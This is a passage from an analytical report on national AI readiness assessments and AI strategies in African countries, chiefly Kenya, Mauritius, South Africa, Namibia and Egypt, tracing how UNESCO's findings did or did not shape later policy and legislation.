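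The strategy also includes results from Oxford Insights' 2023 Government AI Readiness Index. Kenya scored 48.8 out of 100 for innovation capacity, well above the sub-Saharan African average of 32.93, but only 44.44 for data availability. The strategy lists the same score, 40.19, for infrastructure and for the whole government pillar. This may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

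Unlike the RAM, an index of this kind gives ministers a number they can quote and compare. Citizen Digital's *Artificial Intelligence readiness* reported that Kenya came 93rd in the world and eighth in Africa in the 2024 edition. Oxford Insights considers, among other factors, whether a country has a national AI strategy, so publishing one can help a government improve its position before it has carried out any of the plans. This gave Kenya a reason to finish its strategy that was unrelated to UNESCO's findings.

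Even without the readiness assessment, Kenya would probably have published a strategy at about the same time and with much the same themes. UNESCO more likely contributed to its content, supplying a survey of existing laws and gaps and perhaps the idea of ethical impact assessments.

### Kenya since the launch

The ministry divided the work into phases and set indicators for every objective, which satisfies two of the RAM's tests of whether a government can carry out its strategy. Its funding plan was weaker because it gave no total cost for the strategy, though it did propose a national innovation fund drawn from research funding.

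The government has since set up a standing cabinet committee to steer the work, according to CIPIT. In July 2026, sixteen months into the roughly five-year plan, the ministry published its draft policy on AI and emerging technologies for public comment. It had promised the policy in 2025. The draft would create a national council to coordinate policy, and other public bodies, counties, universities and companies would help carry it out.

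Legislation has moved faster than the ministry intended. The strategy put the policy first and left an Act until AI had matured, but the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 reached the Senate while the policy was still in preparation. CIPIT asked how the bill would fit with an unfinished policy. One of the centre's researchers was the strategy's legal expert and another sat on the working group, so it is not a detached observer, but the dates support its point. The AI-specific rules UNESCO called for may therefore become law sooner than the drafters planned. There is no sign that senators introduced the bill because of the assessment.

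Human rights are a harder test of the assessment. *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*, by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, describes an internet shutdown that civil society groups condemned as a violation of rights. Two telecoms companies, Safaricom and Airtel, attributed it to faults in undersea cables. Reports of abductions and disappearances of digital activists then increased, and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights documented at least 82 cases between June and December 2024. UNESCO launched its report at the start of that period, and the ministry was preparing its strategy throughout it.

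The ministry's summary of UNESCO's findings does not cover shutdowns or surveillance of critics. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry listed surveillance among Kenyans' concerns about AI and planned a way for citizens to complain about AI systems, possibly through the ombudsman. How much this protects citizens will depend on whether the complaints body can investigate the security services.

### Mauritius and its second strategy

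Mauritius produced its AI strategy in 2018, long before UNESCO had an assessment method. It was the first by an African state, according to the Government of Kenya. A working group under the secretary to the cabinet prepared it in one month of consultations, which also looked at the country's readiness for AI. According to Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the group saw AI as a remedy for falling productivity, moderate growth and an ageing population. It proposed starting with pilot projects in fields such as manufacturing, health, farming, financial technology and transport, before developing AI into a pillar of the economy. A Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council, with members from government, business and abroad, was to steer the projects and monitor their social and economic effects.

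UNESCO's report on Mauritius was still not public in early 2025, and whether UNESCO and the government have completed it since then is unclear.

The government is now writing a new strategy with help from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). In March 2026, UNDP (2026) described the consultations it had held for the strategy under its own method, the AI Landscape Assessment, but did not mention UNESCO's assessment. It had met energy and telecoms companies, technology suppliers, universities, small businesses, start-ups, and people from health, finance and education. It had also met the national AI unit and the operators of InfoHighway, the platform through which government bodies exchange data.

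The people UNDP consulted wanted more applied AI skills, better rules and systems for sharing data, more computing capacity, and support for start-ups. Because energy companies took part, the discussion of computing power also covered the electricity to run it. But UNDP's list of participants includes no civil society groups, which are expected on a National Stakeholder Team under the RAM, and the priorities it reported contain little on discrimination, gender or legal remedies.

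A large part of the RAM concerns laws, rights and inclusion, while UNDP uses its assessment to help governments adopt AI and expand its use "responsibly and effectively". In Mauritius, UNDP is also helping to write the strategy, along with an implementation roadmap and an investment map for directing money to priority projects. A finance ministry would probably find the investment map more useful than a list of ethical gaps, while a data protection authority might well prefer the RAM.

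*Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 AI readiness assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. Like UNESCO, UNDP did not rank the countries or combine their results into a score. It warned that the countries were not a representative sample, because it had worked where governments asked for help and where its own country programmes made AI a priority.

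Its main argument is that readiness means something different once AI is already in use. Ministries acquire AI through procurement, suppliers' platforms and sector programmes, often before any national plan exists. An assessment should then identify which shortage is holding the country back and where it is becoming dependent on particular suppliers. This is a fair criticism of assessments that treat readiness as preparation for future AI use. It applies less to the RAM's questions about existing public services, such as whether people learn that an AI system has made a decision about them.

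In a small state, two UN assessments also mean two rounds of meetings, possibly with the same few officials. The overlap would matter less if UNDP's team used UNESCO's legal and social findings and concentrated on skills, data and computing.

### South Africa's two assessments

UNESCO's report on South Africa was final by the end of 2024 and is public. Its best-known finding is that only 15% of the population had basic ICT skills and 5% had advanced ones, compared with global averages of roughly 44% and 7.5%. UNESCO also identified economic inequality, job losses from automation and a shortage of entrepreneurs working on AI as pressing concerns.

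South Africa had about a third of the global average for basic skills but two-thirds for advanced skills. UNESCO nevertheless advised its member states in general to prioritize inclusive access to advanced ICT and AI training. UNESCO's own figures for South Africa support the case for basic digital education at least as strongly. Advanced courses can produce more AI specialists, but they do little for the large majority who lack the skills to use an online public service or to move into another job when a machine takes over their work.

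In March 2025 a group of South African institutions launched a separate AI Maturity Assessment. BMZ Digital.Global's *South Africa's readiness for AI integration* names the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants and researchers from the University of the Western Cape. Their German partner was FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development ministry, which was also represented on the steering committee for Kenya's strategy. The two South African government departments responsible for communications and science supported the work.

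The researchers built a framework with eight domains and used ISO standards so that it would also make sense outside South Africa. They wanted to establish what the country can already do with AI, where the gaps are and where it could grow. Companies, public bodies and local governments can adapt the framework to assess themselves, an option the RAM does not offer. The organisers called this the first annual assessment. If they repeat it every year, South Africa will have a record of change, which a single UNESCO report cannot provide.

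BMZ Digital.Global also called it the first of its kind in South Africa and on the continent. That is true only under a narrow definition, because UNESCO had finished a national assessment of South Africa a few months earlier.

The organisers meant their results to contribute to a national AI plan, so in March 2025 the government had two recent assessments to draw on. On paper they complement each other, since UNESCO's is stronger on law and social effects and the German-backed one on organisations' capabilities. Basic skills would be a good place to look for UNESCO's influence on the plan. A funded programme to raise the 15% figure would be a direct response to UNESCO's assessment, but a general promise to train AI specialists could have come from either study or neither.

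## Namibia, Egypt and the later assessments

Namibia launched its assessment report in August 2025, and Egypt launched its own in September. Namibia had no national AI strategy, so its government could use the findings to write one, as Kenya's government could before it. Egypt already had its second national AI strategy.

### From the Windhoek Statement to the assessment

In September 2022, UNESCO held its Southern Africa Sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence in Windhoek, Namibia, where ministers responsible for communications, digital technology and higher education adopted the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa. According to CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the ministers wanted AI to reflect local values and conditions and urged governments to pass data protection laws, close gaps in internet access and set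 up innovation hubs.

Seven co-hosts accepted the statement: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. MISA's *AI Report on Southern Africa* adds that they called for a regional framework to coordinate work on UNESCO's Recommendation. Gaiseb's *Namibia assesses AI readiness* lists all of them except Zambia among the southern African states assessing their readiness. The forum probably helped bring these countries into the RAM. It did less for legislation, since Namibia itself still had no data protection law in mid-2026.

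Namibia had also carried out its own study. In 2022, the government's Task Force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (a common label for AI, robotics and related technologies) reported that the country had too little digital infrastructure and too few skilled workers, and that it needed clearer policies. The task force proposed a national AI institute to oversee AI projects, recruit experts and encourage new companies, according to Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*. They write as insiders, since all three work for the National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), the state body that carried out the readiness assessment with UNESCO and the education ministry.

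The task force also recommended a national AI working group, which the NCRST now runs. The group contributed to the assessment and is helping to develop the national AI strategy. The findings can therefore inform policy more directly than in Kenya, where different ministries led the assessment and the strategy.

### What the assessors found in Namibia

At least four parts of the government share responsibility for digital policy. The ICT ministry carries out digital policy and oversees the communications regulator, while the education ministry is in charge of innovation. The NCRST regulates science and technology, and the prime minister's office manages ICT and data policy in the public sector. CIPIT reports that the assessors found unclear mandates, overlapping duties and little coordination, with a risk of duplicated work.

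CIPIT names four legal instruments that support ethical AI. Parliament had passed only two of them, the Access to Information Act and the Electronic Transactions Act, and not the Data Protection Bill or the Cybercrime Bill. The 2023 version of the Data Protection Bill would cover manual and automated processing and give people recourse against profiling and discriminatory algorithms. Meanwhile, the government is expanding digital services that use personal data without a general law to protect those data.

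The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation reported that Namibia also had no laws on AI procurement. This may be the most urgent legal gap, because a contract signed without requirements on testing, data or liability is hard to correct later.

Internet access was uneven. Peters and colleagues, citing the assessment, report that 1,311 of 2,004 schools (65.4%) had an internet connection in 2023. They also report that 3G coverage was 92.7%, but only 64.4% of the population used the internet. Unreliable electricity in remote areas is part of the problem, and the assessors also pointed to the cost of internet access and a lack of devices.

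Later budget papers show that 4G coverage varied widely across Namibia. Kaira's *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* reports that 4G reached 88.4% of the population nationally, but coverage ranged from 99% in Oshana, in the north, to 49% in Kunene, in the north-west. An AI service that needs a fast mobile connection would therefore be out of reach for about half of Kunene's people, even if they could all afford a phone.

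The assessors also found that the public knew little about AI and that the media and civil society had limited capacity to examine it critically. Dino Ballotti, the deputy education minister, said at the launch that this undermined "inclusive policy dialogue and democratic oversight", according to The Brief's *Policy and infrastructure gaps found in Namibia’s AI readiness* (2025). This limited capacity also weakens the assessment, because civil society groups need expertise in AI to challenge a draft.

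### The recommendations and an early objection

The assessors' main recommendations were a national AI strategy, an advisory council drawn from different parts of society, regulations specific to AI and a "national responsible AI institute". Van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* also mentions more specific proposals, such as updating the National Gender Policy for digital life and including indigenous languages in AI plans.

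The advice on where to use AI was much less selective. It listed nine priority sectors, from food security and water to mining and logistics, and described broadcasting and tourism as promising. A small administration cannot prioritize eleven sectors at once. The NCRST's own list of health, agriculture, water and energy is shorter and more useful.

An opinion piece in The Namibian, *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, criticised the assessment for offering little that was new, since the task force had already called for an AI institute, better digital skills, stronger infrastructure and ethical governance. The criticism is fair on those four points. The finding on procurement, the account of who is responsible for what and the data on schools are more useful to officials, because they identify specific obstacles to general ambitions. But much of Namibia's problem in 2025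 was that the government had not yet acted on advice it already had.

### Reports of a strategy that did not exist

In February 2025, six months before the assessment report came out in Namibia, IT News Africa's *Nambia Launches National AI Strategy* (2025) reported that the country had officially launched a strategy, with a National AI Council supported by sector working groups. CIPIT then relied heavily on this article in *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*, its commentary on the "recently launched" strategy. The commentary praised the decentralised structure but acknowledged that nobody had published the strategy's text.

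Ballotti contradicted these reports at the launch in August, when he said that Namibia had "no dedicated national AI strategy or policy". Peters and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that it still had none. CIPIT later rewrote its commentary around the assessment report and added a note about the revision, but both versions remained online.

The February article probably described a plan that officials had announced but not yet carried out. The Brief (2025) reported that in June 2025 the speaker of the National Assembly, Saara Kuugongelwa-Amadhila, still spoke of the same council and working groups as future plans. The assessment report does not commit the government to anything, so counting it as Namibia's national AI strategy overstates the country's progress.

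### Namibia since the launch

| Measure | By the end of 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | None | Consultations begun; no sign of a published text |
| Advisory council | Recommended | No sign that the government had set it up |
| AI Act | ICT ministry had a draft bill | Minister put the strategy first |
| Data Protection Bill | Not passed | Still in preparation in mid-2026 |
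| Cybercrime Bill | Not passed | Still in preparation in mid-2026 |
| National AI institute | Recommended in 2022 and again in 2025 | Opened on 23 September 2026 |

The government seems to have changed its mind about whether a strategy or a law should come first. In September 2025 Emma Theofelus, the ICT minister, told parliament that Namibia was developing an AI Act, and one of her officials said the ministry already had a draft, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2025). She later said that the government had put a strategy ahead of legislation so that it could first set guiding principles, and that the NCRST had begun consultations on the strategy, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia taps Deloitte for AI*. That headline overstates Deloitte's role, since the article mostly describes a meeting at which the firm offered advice.

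Putting the strategy first is a reasonable choice for a country with few AI specialists in government, and Kenya's ministry planned the same sequence. But it postpones the AI-specific rules that the assessors wanted. The argument for waiting doesn't apply to a data protection law, which Namibia needs whether or not it ever regulates AI separately.

Van der Walt reports in *Data protection bill returns to parliament* that in August 2025 Theofelus expected the bill to return to parliament the following month, about 12 years after work on it began. A researcher at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a Namibian think tank, said the public had not seen the latest version. According to the 2026/27 budget papers, a cabinet committee had approved the bill and sent it to the justice ministry for further review, and the Cybercrime Bill was fully drafted and due in parliament within the month.

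By mid-2026 Theofelus was still describing both bills as being finalised, according to ITWeb Africa's *Namibia pushes cyber security reforms*. The delay was part of a wider problem. *Sixteen months later, no law passed* (Guchu, 2026) reported that parliament had passed none of the seven government bills before it when its mid-year recess began in July. A better assessment report would have done little to speed up the passage of bills.

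The clearest sign of the assessment's influence is the National Artificial Intelligence Institute, which the NCRST opened on 23 September 2026. The commission organised it around four gaps from the assessment, according to *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026). These are probably the four main obstacles the assessors identified: no regulatory framework for AI, too little expertise, poor infrastructure and low public awareness.

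The task force had proposed an institute in 2022, and the national development plan for 2025–2031 also called for an AI research centre, so the idea did not come from the assessment. But the institute's structure is linked to the assessment's findings, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything in Morocco or Senegal. The assessment seems to have influenced what the institute will work on, and perhaps gave the NCRST an argument for opening it when it did. Whether the institute can close any of the gaps depends on its budget and staff. It cannot close the regulatory gap alone, because a research body can draft rules but parliament has to pass them.

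*Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (Shiimi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the cabinet told the ICT ministry and the prime minister's office to write an internal policy on civil servants' use of AI. The order brings together two of the bodies whose divided responsibilities the assessors had criticised. The policy could also include rules on how ministries buy AI tools, which would fill the procurement gap without waiting for parliament.

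### Egypt's assessment

Amr Talaat, Egypt's minister of communications and information technology, launched the country's assessment report in Giza in early September 2025. Benamara (2025) reported in *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* that the ministry had worked on it with UNESCO's office for Egypt and Sudan, and that the European Union had paid for it. The recommendations cover three priority areas: regulation, institutions and capacity.

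Egypt's report was not yet public when it was launched in September 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*, so that may not be its publication date. It is unclear whether the ministry or UNESCO has released the full text since. Announcements of the launch describe an analysis of Egypt's laws, policies, institutions and technology, but without the text, outsiders cannot check what the assessors criticised or how strongly.

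Mohamed Farahat, the assessment's lead expert, wrote about AI in science in 2026. He argued that Egypt's strategies and achievements showed it was ready to use AI in research, but thought it needed comprehensive frameworks for AI governance, data protection and ethics to prevent misuse. He also wanted a guideline for researchers with a section on neurotechnology (devices that record or influence brain activity). These are his own views and may differ from the assessment's, but they suggest that regulation was still incomplete.

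### What Egypt can have incorporated into its strategy

Middle East AI News wrote that the assessment's recommendations were being incorporated into Egypt's second national AI strategy, for 2025–2030. Egypt launched its first strategy in 2021 and its second in January 2025, so the recommendations came too late to shape the second as launched. *Egypt's MCIT, UNESCO launch national AI Readiness Assessment* (El Sayed, 2025) dates the start of the ministry and UNESCO's first consultations for the assessment to 17 February 2025. The report followed almost seven months later.

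The recommendations therefore cannot have shaped the strategy as first published. As in Senegal, officials could still use them to carry out the strategy or revise it before its term ends.

The second strategy has six pillars: governance, infrastructure, technology, data, ecosystem and talent. It also provides for a national Arabic language model, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. The governance and talent pillars overlap with the assessment's priorities of regulation and capacity, so a new AI law or training course could result from the strategy alone.

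One follow-up in 2026 does have a documented link to the RAM. Between March and May, UNESCO ran a three-part AI course for more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026). The EU paid for the course, and UNESCO delivered it under the RAM with the communications ministry. The course is a result in the third priority area, capacity, and it reached well beyond the ministry in charge of AI. But UNESCO and its donor were carrying out UNESCO's own recommendation, so the course is weaker evidence of a change in government policy than one the ministries had paid for themselves.

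### Mozambique, Malawi, Nigeria and Ghana

Mozambique's report was final by the end of 2024, before Namibia's or Egypt's, and Malawi's was due by June 2025. When Namibia launched its report in August 2025, Gaiseb named Mozambique and Malawi among the countries assessing their readiness but did not say how far either had got. Both governments had accepted the Windhoek Statement in 2022, but it is unclear whether either had drafted a national AI strategy by the end of 2025.

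Nigeria's government released a draft strategy in August 2024, almost two years before it launched its assessment report in June 2026. The assessment could therefore inform only the strategy's execution or later revisions, much as in Egypt.

Ghana's government drafted a strategy even earlier, in 2022, at about the time UNESCO was completing the RAM. The strategy covers 2023–2033. The country has since launched a readiness assessment, but there is no record of a finished report by the end of 2025. The assessors can at least compare the ten-year plan with conditions several years into its term and ask which of its actions the government has funded.
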